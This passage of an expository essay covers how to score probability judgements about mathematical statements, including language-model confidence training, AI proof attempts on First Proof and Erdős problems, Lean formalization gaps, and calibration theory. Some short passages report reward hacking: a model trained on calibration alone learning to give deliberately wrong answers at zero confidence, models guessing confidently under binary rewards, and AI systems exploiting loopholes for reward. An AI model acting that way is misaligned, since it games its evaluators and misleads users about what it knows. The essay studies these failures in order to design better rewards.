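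Another method is to ask the model the same question many times. If it answers 17 in 14 of 20 attempts, a researcher can report a confidence of 70% in that answer. This figure directly measures only how often the model gives the answer. It is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the answer is correct if wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence of 100%. The method is also hard to apply to proofs, since two correct proofs of a theorem may have very little in common.

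### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Developers usually train models to reason about mathematics by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, and "I don't know" gets 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, and compare the models to students guessing in an exam. The tests that developers use to compare models often have the same flaw. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists two widely used collections of mathematics problems, MATH and Omni-MATH, among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to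 score the established tests differently, because adding new tests for false statements would not remove the incentive to guess on the old ones.

One possible change is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score for answering is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is positive only when p is above 90%. But the grader learns only whether the model's confidence was above or below 90%. To learn more, the grader has to ask for a probability and score it.

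### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

A right answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1.

It might seem that a model could exploit this reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, since it is easy to be calibrated about those. The formula for the expected Brier score shows why this doesn't pay. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

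p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. That maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A log penalty is also strictly proper, but it fails here. For an honest confidence, the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

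The score's derivative is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, so in that range a better answer gets a lower score.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Expected reward, log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

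With the log penalty, an honest answer scores lower than a surely wrong answer given zero confidence, unless the honest answer is at least about 65% likely to be right. If a model's best answer to a hard problem had a 50% chance of being right, the model would score higher by writing nonsense and giving it a confidence of 0.

The size of the penalty also matters. If a developer doubled the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest confidence of p would be p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 50%. Damani and colleagues show that other bounded proper scores also work if the reward for a correct answer is large enough relative to the penalty. They warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could teach a large model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, since those answers get a perfect calibration score.

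Even the safe version gives little reward for progress on very hard problems. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to the expected reward with the Brier penalty, compared with 0.01 under right-or-wrong grading.

### Calibration on mathematics problems

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic questions. Damani and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on three collections, ranging from school word problems to competition questions.

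In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the fraction of answers that were right, calculated over ten groups. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the Brier score a model would get by always stating its overall success rate.

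| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Brier penalty after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Right-or-wrong training produced many more correct answers, but the model's stated confidence was useless. Its Brier score in the table, 0.28, is slightly worse than the 0.27 it would have had by claiming certainty about every answer. Adding the Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and made the stated confidence informative enough to score better than any single value used for every answer. The warm-up, on 500 worked examples of analysing one's own uncertainty, improved the stated confidence further.

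A separate classifier, trained to predict when the right-or-wrong model would be correct, did about as well on mathematics, with a discrimination of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.15. But it requires two large models and carried over less well to other subjects. On five sets of questions outside mathematics, the calibration error was 0.49 for the right-or-wrong model, 0.27 to 0.33 with a classifier, and 0.25 for the model trained with the Brier penalty. The warm-up lowered the last figure to 0.18, but it also lowered the share of right answers from 50.9% to 43.8%.

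A large average gap of 25 percentage points appeared when the model moved from mathematics problems to other test questions. Good calibration on textbook problems is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on research conjectures, which differ from them in other ways.

Asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty improves its calibration much less than training does. In an experiment with general knowledge questions, a written analysis lowered the right-or-wrong model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the Brier penalty lowered it to 0.09 without an analysis and 0.03 with one. Damani and colleagues also cite Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so when they reason for longer.

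Damani and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidences were coherent. They generated many answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but often exceeded 1 on others. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence still led to the right answer more often than giving every answer an equal vote.

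The strongest systems of 2026 answer nearly all school and competition problems correctly, which leaves few wrong answers to test their confidence on. Research problems are a better test, but the developers' staff often decide which proofs to vouch for, so the results reflect their judgement as well as the model's.

### First Proof

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week. The questions asked for proofs, so the relevant probability was that a given text was a correct proof.

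The organizers had first tried the questions on AI models. Scientific American reported that the models produced confident proofs for all ten and that only two were correct. A reader who was certain that every proof was correct would have had a Brier score of 0.80.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the questions and posted attempts at all ten. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) gives five of them a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry and chosen the best of several attempts, so the confidence partly reflects their judgment.

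*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, a research agent that generates proofs and checks them in ordinary mathematical language. The versions used different underlying models and had no human help. Both offered proofs for the same six problems and none for the other four.

| Source of the proofs | Proofs put forward as correct | Proofs that held up |
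|---|---|---|
| Models in the organizers' own test | 10 | 2 |
| Aletheia, version A | 6 | 4 |
| Aletheia, version B | 6 | 5 |
| Google's choice between the two versions | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI, including problem 2 | 6 | 5 |

The last row relies on OpenAI's own assessment. The Aletheia figures come from mathematicians whom Google consulted, some of whom had ties to the company. For problem 8, five of seven mathematicians accepted version B's proof. The seven largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much detail a proof needs.

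Google's choice drew on human expertise, so the rows for the separate versions are better evidence of how reliable the system is by itself. At the end, a model graded each proof as correct, fixable or wrong. It passed ten of the twelve without changes, and the experts accepted eight of those. It revised the other two, and the experts accepted one. The other revised proof assumed a rule about symmetries without checking its conditions.

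These samples are too small to establish calibration. OpenAI gave no numerical confidence, but if it had been 95% sure of each of six proofs and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong proof would still have been 26%.

Aletheia gave no answer to four problems, which is also a kind of confidence judgement. Feng and colleagues designed it to return nothing when it had no convincing proof, because they expected many mathematicians to prefer fewer but more reliable answers. The missing answers indicated only what Aletheia could prove within its time limit, and another AI system might still solve those problems. OpenAI's model produced proofs for two of the four, problems 4 and 6, that the company considers likely correct.

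The organizers did not grade the first round. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they designed the next round, which ran from March to June, as a formal benchmark. Nature reported that the best of the four systems, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten new problems. Scientific American reported that six or seven of the problems received an essentially correct answer from at least one system. A future round could test calibration with little extra work by requiring each system to give the probability that graders will accept each of its proofs.

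### The Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind had tried an earlier version of Aletheia on a much larger set, all 700 problems then marked as open in the database of Erdős problems (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Human experts could not have checked 700 proofs, so the agent's own checker selected which ones they would read.

| Stage | Number |
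|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the AI checker | 212 |
| Solutions that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Someone who knew only that a solution had passed the checker should have given it a 32% chance of being technically correct and a 6.5% chance of solving the intended problem. Most of the technically correct solutions relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, which often made it trivial.

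The study cannot show how well the checker separated good solutions from bad ones, because nobody graded the solutions to the 488 problems that the checker filtered out. Some of those solutions may have been correct. Grading a random sample of perhaps fifty would have given a rough estimate.

Even trained mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was correct. Four of the five who read the first solution to problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth thought that one step, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. They never agreed, and the team published a different solution. To label a written proof correct or incorrect, a scorer must therefore decide in advance whose verdict counts.

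Nine of the thirteen meaningful solutions were already in the literature, so a problem listed as "open" in such a database may already have been solved. Anyone collecting credences in open problems should check whether the answer was available to the forecasters, or to the models during training.

In the First Proof test two months later, experts accepted 9 of 12 Aletheia proofs, compared with 13 of 200 here. Better models and software probably account for part of the improvement, but the First Proof questions were also written by specialists who knew exactly what they meant to ask.

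### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The largest body of AI proofs is OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they regard as normal for research mathematics.

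A reader who gave every manuscript a 99% chance of surviving would have expected about seven failures. Three failures in the first few days are consistent with that, but specialists had barely begun to check the rest. The three also failed for the same reason, so they count as a single error when judging calibration.

Assigning credences is also harder when proofs depend on one another. OpenAI's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions uses two other new results from the release. A reader who is 97% sure of each of those two results' proofs and of the remaining argument, and who treats the three as independent, should be about 91% sure of the whole proof.

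Scoring mathematicians' credences in the original conjectures requires knowing how many the model proved and how many it refuted. The count of 78 counterexamples does not give these numbers, because refuting a claim can prove a conjecture. The result on Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, refutes the claim that an algorithm can decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions, and so proves the conjecture that no such algorithm exists.

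The share also depends on which problems are included. If all 78 counterexamples belonged to the 234 or so problems that OpenAI counts as fully solved, they would make up a third of that group, compared with 21% of the whole release. A proper count would require fixing the wording of each conjecture first, then recording whether each fully settled one was true or false.

### Formal proofs as a source of truth values

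Checking proofs by hand is slow, and even experts disagree about some of them. Formal proofs avoid both difficulties, so a system that proves or refutes statements in Lean can supply truth values in bulk.

AlphaProof's developers translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements, and the system learned by trying to prove or disprove them. One problem could yield many statements because its translations differed, and even a faulty translation was a well-defined statement to practise on. The same procedure could supply thousands of test questions for calibration. A researcher would ask a model for its credence in each statement, run a prover on the statement and its negation, and score the model's credences in the statements that the prover settled.

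That sample would have the bias described earlier, since it would include only statements the prover could settle. This can still exclude most open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, and it settled nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Theorems already proved by mathematicians are easier to collect in large numbers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* contains Lean versions of research papers, though its developers warn that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

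### When the formal statement is not the intended one

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, adds two reasons to be careful with AI-written code. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes to get a reward. The post recommends several tests before trusting such code, and notes that in November nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's October release.

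About 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. But the code does not always prove the paper's main result. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, and the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

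A formal proof of part of a paper is sometimes enough to settle a conjecture. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one exception, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. One exception refutes the conjecture, so a scorer can count it as false. The claim that there are infinitely many still depends on the written proofs.

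A harder case is a formal statement that looks right but differs from the intended one in some detail. In the Erdős study, Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as the database stated it. The database had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had made a mistake in writing it down.

Errors of this kind are probably overrepresented among settled statements, because they often make a problem easier. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements contain such an error, and that a prover settles 80% of those but only 5% of the other 950. It will settle 40 faulty statements and about 48 faithful ones, so nearly half of the settled statements will be faulty, compared with 5% of the original set. Similarly, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions in the Erdős study answered an unintended question.

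Wrong truth values also distort the scores. Suppose that 100 intended statements are all true, but two are recorded as false because their formal versions contain errors. A forecaster who gives every statement 99.9% gets an average log score of 0.14, while one who gives 98% gets 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. The 98% forecaster does better only because 98% of the statements are recorded as true. Under the Brier score, both get about 0.020. A researcher who uses the log score on formal statements should therefore have people compare a random sample of the settled ones with their originals, and estimate how many recorded truth values are wrong before rewarding or penalizing confidence above 98%.

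## Which scores reward a reasoner whose probabilities are useful

A researcher with a large set of reliable truth values still has to choose which score to calculate. People use a forecaster's probabilities to decide which lemmas to attempt and which conjectures to drop, and a forecaster can score very well by some measures without helping them decide.

### Calibration without knowledge

The forecaster in the first section who assigns 50% to every item in a list of statements and their negations is calibrated only because half of the list is true. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can be calibrated even when the list lacks that structure.

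Their forecaster judges statements one at a time and learns whether each is true before judging the next. If it chooses its probabilities by a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can present a true statement whenever the forecast will be below 50% and a false one otherwise, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Such sequences of statements exist within mathematics, such as the sentences about their own prices in the section on logical induction.

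Foster and Vohra choose each forecast at random, so that the opponent knows the odds of each forecast but not which one will be chosen. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that this is enough. Suppose the opponent had to announce a strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the chance that the next statement will be true and state it to the nearest 10%. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 percentage points, and the remaining differences are due to chance and average out. By the minimax theorem of game theory, announcing a strategy first does not worsen a player's average result when players may randomize. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does as well without knowing the opponent's.

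The method works on any sequence of statements, even if the forecaster doesn't understand them. Hu and Wu (2024) report in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that, in the original version, the average gap between the stated probability and the fraction of statements that are true shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3) after T forecasts. Making eight times as many forecasts therefore halves the guaranteed upper bound on the gap. Like the strongest calibration guarantee for logical inductors, the method depends on learning soon after each forecast whether the statement is true, so it can't be used for open conjectures.

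Foster and Hart (2023) show how little calibration requires, using the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Similarly, a reasoner who gives 50% to each of the statements "1 is odd", "2 is odd", "3 is odd" and so on is calibrated.

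A tester could expose that forecaster by checking the odd and even positions separately. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomized forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer program can carry out.

### What a calibration test can show

Coherent forecasters also have trouble learning from a bad calibration record. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who get feedback must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. This holds for any selection of their forecasts, as long as they decide whether to include each one before learning its answer. The proof needs only a probability distribution over the possible sequences of answers, so it also covers a mathematician who is coherent relative to a weaker logic.

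Reasoner B from the first section gave 90% to fifty statements, of which ten were false. If B was coherent and learned each answer before judging the next statement, B had to put the chance of ten or more being false at only 2.5%. B's latest 90% already took the whole record into account, so Dawid concluded that it would be incoherent for B to start saying 80% instead to match the record. Dawid thought forecasters should make such corrections anyway, and lost some confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

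In a published comment, Joseph Kadane replied that no one could state such a distribution, because it would have to specify how the forecaster would respond to every future discovery. This reply is especially convincing for mathematics, where a reasoner has not worked out all the consequences of their own beliefs and so can learn something new from a poor record.

Dawid had wondered whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. Suppose an event given probability x happens with probability x + 50% if x is at most 50%, and with probability 100% − x otherwise. Events given 30% then happen 80% of the time, and those given 90% happen 10% of the time. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this problem only by randomizing its forecasts.

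Other tests have the same weakness as calibration. Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about them can also nearly always pass it by randomizing their forecasts in a suitable way.

That theorem puts no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a simple test that is much harder for such a forecaster to pass. The data encode a large number followed by its factors, and the test fails any forecaster who did not give high probability to the correct factors. Someone who knows how the data were generated will pass. An ignorant forecaster who could pass on every sequence would have a fast way to factor large numbers, which cryptographers have long assumed does not exist. Hard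 mathematical questions whose answers the tester knows are therefore a better test of knowledge than a long record of calibration.

Foster and Vohra add that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot show whether a single forecaster is good, because the best achievable score depends on the unknown probabilities. For mathematical statements the best score is always 0, but a reasoner may lack the computing power to get near it.

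### A score as an average over decisions

Proper scores are also directly connected to decisions. Suppose a proof of a lemma is worth 1, an attempt takes effort worth c, and an attempt always succeeds if the lemma is true. A person with credence x in the lemma should attempt a proof if x is greater than c. Compared with someone who knows whether the lemma is true, they lose 1 − c if they pass up a true lemma and c if they attempt a false one.

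Now average this loss over all costs between 0 and 1. For a true lemma, the person loses only when the cost is above x, so the average is

∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − x)²/2.

For a false lemma, they lose only when the cost is below x, and the average is

∫₀ˣ c dc = x²/2.

In both cases this is half the Brier score. If we instead weight each loss by 1/(c(1 − c)), the same integrals give −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the log score.

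The statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted total of losses over simple decisions about whether to act. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein infers from this that a person who calculates the expected practical loss from holding a credence is already using a proper scoring rule.

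Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. This suits someone deciding whether to rely on an unchecked result, but may not suit someone choosing which lemmas to attempt.

### Choosing which lemmas to attempt

Suppose the 100 statements that reasoners A and B judged in the first section are lemmas. Trying to prove one takes 1 unit of effort, and a proof is worth 1.6 units. An attempt is then worthwhile when the credence is above 1/1.6, or 62.5%. A gave every lemma 50%, so A tries none and gains 0. B gave 90% to fifty lemmas, of which 40 were true, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 10 were true. B tries the first fifty, proves 40, and gains 40 × 1.6 − 50 = 14 units.

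If a proof is worth only 1.15, the threshold rises to 87%. B still tries fifty lemmas, but now ends up with 40 × 1.15 − 50 = −4, while A still has 0. The last column of the table shows what B would gain by saying 80% and 20%, the true fractions, instead of 90% and 10%.

| Value of a proof | Threshold | A's gain | B's gain | B's gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 87% | 0 | −4 | 0 |
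| 1.6 | 62.5% | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 33% | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 17% | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| 12 | 8% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Although A is perfectly calibrated and B is not, B gains more when a proof is worth 1.6 or 3. A gains more when a proof is worth 1.15 or 6, despite having a worse Brier score (0.25 against B's 0.17). We therefore can't tell which reasoner will do better from calibration or the Brier score alone, because we also need to know the threshold.

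B's calibration error of 0.01, from the first section, comes entirely from thresholds between 10% and 20% and between 80% and 90%, the only ranges where B's overconfidence leads to bad decisions. B's discrimination of 0.09 comes from thresholds between 20% and 80%, where sorting the lemmas into two groups changes the decision.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, in which the forecaster with the better Brier score is less useful. Half of a long series of events happen. The first forecaster always says 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. The second says only 0% or 100%, is right four times out of five in each case, and has a better (lower) score of 0.20. A user must bet on every event. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't happen wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. The user earns an average of 0.4 per event by trusting the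 first forecaster, but only 0.3 by trusting the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has a counterexample of this type.

### Measures for an unknown decision

Researchers have therefore looked for measures that protect users with any threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues compare what a user gets by trusting the forecasts with what they would get from a constant forecast equal to the base rate. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall over all decision problems with bounded payoffs. Since every such problem is a mixture of simple threshold problems, checking those alone gives the error to within a factor of 2.

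A small U-calibration error is easier to guarantee than a small ordinary calibration error. A randomized forecaster can keep its total U-calibration error over T forecasts to about √T on any sequence. No method can guarantee a total ordinary calibration error below about T^0.543, a bound that improves on an earlier one of T^0.528. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites recent proofs that, for questions with many possible answers, the number of forecasts needed for calibration can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

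A forecaster can be plainly miscalibrated and still have zero U-calibration error. This happens if the forecaster says 25% for statements that all turn out false and 75% for statements that all turn out true, because trusting these forecasts is never worse than using the base rate. Hu and Wu proposed a stricter measure, calibration decision loss. It is the most that any user whose payoffs vary by at most 1 could gain, on average per forecast, by replacing each stated probability with the fraction of statements with that probability that turned out true.

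If ECE is the average gap between stated probability and fraction true, Hu and Wu show that

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

For reasoner B the average gap is 0.1, so the loss must be between 0.01 and 0.2. It is 0.1, and a familiar decision problem produces it. For each statement, the user can look for a proof, look for a counterexample or do neither. The user gives up just under 0.9 for each search and gains 1 if they have picked the right side. A user who trusts B looks for 50 proofs and 50 counterexamples and succeeds 80 times, gaining 80 but giving up almost 90. With the corrected probabilities of 80% and 20%, the user would do neither and lose nothing.

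B's U-calibration error on the same scale is also 0.1, because a user who trusted the base rate would not search either. A's error is 0 on both measures, yet B's probabilities are more useful than A's in the lemma problem whenever a proof is worth between 1.25 and 5. A low error on either measure means that users can safely act on the probabilities as stated, but the probabilities may still give them no useful information.

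Calibration decision loss is also hard to estimate. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in a sample are identical, so correcting each one to the fraction of statements given that probability that are true replaces it with 0 or 1. The measured loss is then at least 1/9, however large the sample.

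They prove that no measure can both protect everyone who acts on the exact probabilities and approach zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster. They therefore let users round the probabilities before acting. With simple rounding, the number of levels should grow as the cube root of the sample size, which gives about seven levels for 300 settled statements. They also propose a measure with soft boundaries between the levels, which protects users who round in the prescribed way and needs a sample close to the smallest possible size.

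### When honesty makes calibration look worse

Anyone who knows they will be judged on calibration has a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a researcher draws 100 lemmas at random from a large pool. A specialist can sort the pool into two halves, one in which 80% of the lemmas are true and one in which 20% are. If the specialist honestly says 80% and 20%, chance variation produces an average calibration gap of about 0.045. If the specialist says 50% for every lemma, the average gap is about 0.040, because one large group varies less than two small ones.

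*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Nika Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities can expect the lowest error by stating them. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that under all the earlier calibration measures it considers, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error and often lowers it.

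Their measure, averaged two-bin calibration error, is the first to be perfectly truthful. A cut-off between 0 and 1 divides the forecasts into two groups, those below it and those at or above it. Each group's total is the sum of the differences between forecast and truth value. The error at that cut-off is the sum of the two squared totals, divided by the square of the number of forecasts, and the measure is the average error over all cut-offs. The standard measures divide each squared total by the size of its group, which penalizes a forecaster for using several groups.

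For the 100 lemmas, the specialist now expects a lower error by being honest (0.0016) than by always saying 50% (0.0025). Both errors shrink towards zero as the number of lemmas grows, because both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected Brier scores stay at 0.16 and 0.25. A truthful calibration measure therefore removes the reward for hiding knowledge, but we still need an ordinary proper score to reward forecasters who know more.

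Protecting users and rewarding honesty can also conflict. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found that U-calibration gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. They also proved a limit on measures for sequential forecasts that protect all users and give an error of at most about √T for saying 50% on each of T fair coin tosses. Under any such measure, there are situations where an honest forecaster's error grows in proportion to T, while a dishonest forecaster can keep it to about √T.

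The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. For that case, Qiao and Zhao offer a measure called step calibration. It is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the number of true statements with forecasts at or below the cut-off and the number expected from those forecasts. B's is 5, because B's fifty forecasts of 10% implied five true statements and ten were true. Averaging this measure over random subsets of the forecasts makes it nearly truthful.

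### The cost of thinking

Scoring rules also don't account for the effort of thinking, which was part of Savage's difficulty. Suppose A could sort the lemmas into B's two groups by checking a few small cases of each. A could then assign each lemma a probability of 80% or 20%, depending on its group, and A's Brier score would improve from 0.25 to 0.16 however useful the lemmas were.

The practical gain from the checks depends on the threshold. If a proof is worth 1.6, the checks raise A's total from 0 to 14, a gain of 0.14 per lemma. If a proof is worth 3, the gain is 0.20 per lemma. If it is worth 1.15 or 12, the checks gain nothing, because A would make the same decisions without them. At 0.10 per lemma, running the checks would be worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the last two, though the score improves by the same amount in all four.

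I. J. Good held that a rational person should take the time and effort of thinking into account when making a decision, and called this type II rationality. MacFie notes that some models in game theory do this by making a player's payoff depend on running time. A contest for reasoners could do the same by subtracting the price of the computing used from the value of the lemmas proved. The resulting score would be more informative than a Brier score, but only about problems with similar costs and values. MacFie's simpler approach is to fix the budget, which lets people with different thresholds use the results.

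### Easy questions and worthless ones

Reasoners who choose their own questions can improve their scores without improving their judgement. If A added 900 simple sums such as 17 + 25 = 42 and gave each 100%, A's average Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.025.

One remedy is to score everyone on the same list. Another is to compare each forecast with a public reference probability r, and to pay the difference between the reference's Brier score and the reasoner's. The payment is still strictly proper, because the reasoner cannot affect the reference's score. A reasoner who honestly states a credence of q expects to gain

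(q − r)².

Simple sums now earn nothing, because the reference is already at 100%. A specialist who gives 80% to a lemma whose reference is 50% expects to gain 0.09. Reasoners therefore have a reason to look for statements where they know something the reference does not reflect.

Unfortunately, they can manufacture such statements. Anyone can multiply two large secret primes and propose the statement "the smaller prime factor of this number ends in 7". The last digit of a large prime is 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often, so the reference should be near 25%. If the statement is true, its author gives it 100% and gains 0.56 for knowing something the public doesn't, even though nobody needed the answer.

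A scorer can discourage this by weighting each statement by its importance. The rule remains proper as long as someone other than the forecaster sets the weights beforehand. But the weights have to come from outside the scoring rule. Giving a lemma a weight of 1.6 rather than 1.15 requires judging what would follow from it, and a reasoner may be excellent at estimating whether lemmas are true without ever proposing one that people want to prove.

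### Paying for an answer nobody can check

When somebody needs the answer to a hard computation, a scoring rule may be enough to get it. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) describes a prover with unlimited computing power who cares only about money, and a verifier with little computing power who wants to know how many settings of n on/off switches satisfy a list of rules. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, too many for the verifier to check.

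The prover first reports a number y, which amounts to saying that a random setting satisfies the rules with probability p = y/2^n. The verifier then picks one setting at random and checks it, which is easy. Let b be 1 if the setting satisfies the rules and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier pays

2 − 2(p − b)²,

which is 2 minus twice the Brier score. If the true fraction of satisfying settings is q, the prover's expected payment is 2 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)². This is highest when p equals q, so a selfish prover reports the exact count. The verifier learns the answer from one message and one random check, without ever seeing a proof.

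The verifier's choice of setting is random, unlike the truth value of a conjecture, so the usual argument for proper scores applies. Azar and Micali show that the method works for every counting problem in #P. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) uses a scoring rule with several provers for problems in the larger class NEXP.

The incentive to be exact can be extremely small. With ten switches and 256 satisfying settings out of 1,024, a prover who reports the true count earns an expected 1.625. One who always reports half of the settings earns 1.5 without computing anything, so even a little computing effort could outweigh the gain from finding the true count. With 100 switches, a count that is wrong by one lowers the prover's expected reward by about 10^(−60). *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* names such small differences in reward as one of the main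 obstacles to practical use.

The same problem limits the method's use for conjectures. A prover could report how many of 2^100 candidates are counterexamples. If exactly one exists, the prover would earn only about 10^(−60) more by reporting it than by reporting none, which is too little to motivate a hard calculation.

### Whether to look for a proof or a counterexample

A mathematician working on an open conjecture has to decide which way to try to settle it. Let q be their credence in the conjecture. Suppose a year's work would find a proof with probability s if the conjecture is true, and a year's search would find a counterexample with probability t if it is false. If both kinds of work cost the same and both results are equally valuable, the mathematician should look for a proof when qs is greater than (1 − q)t, which means that

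q > t/(s + t).

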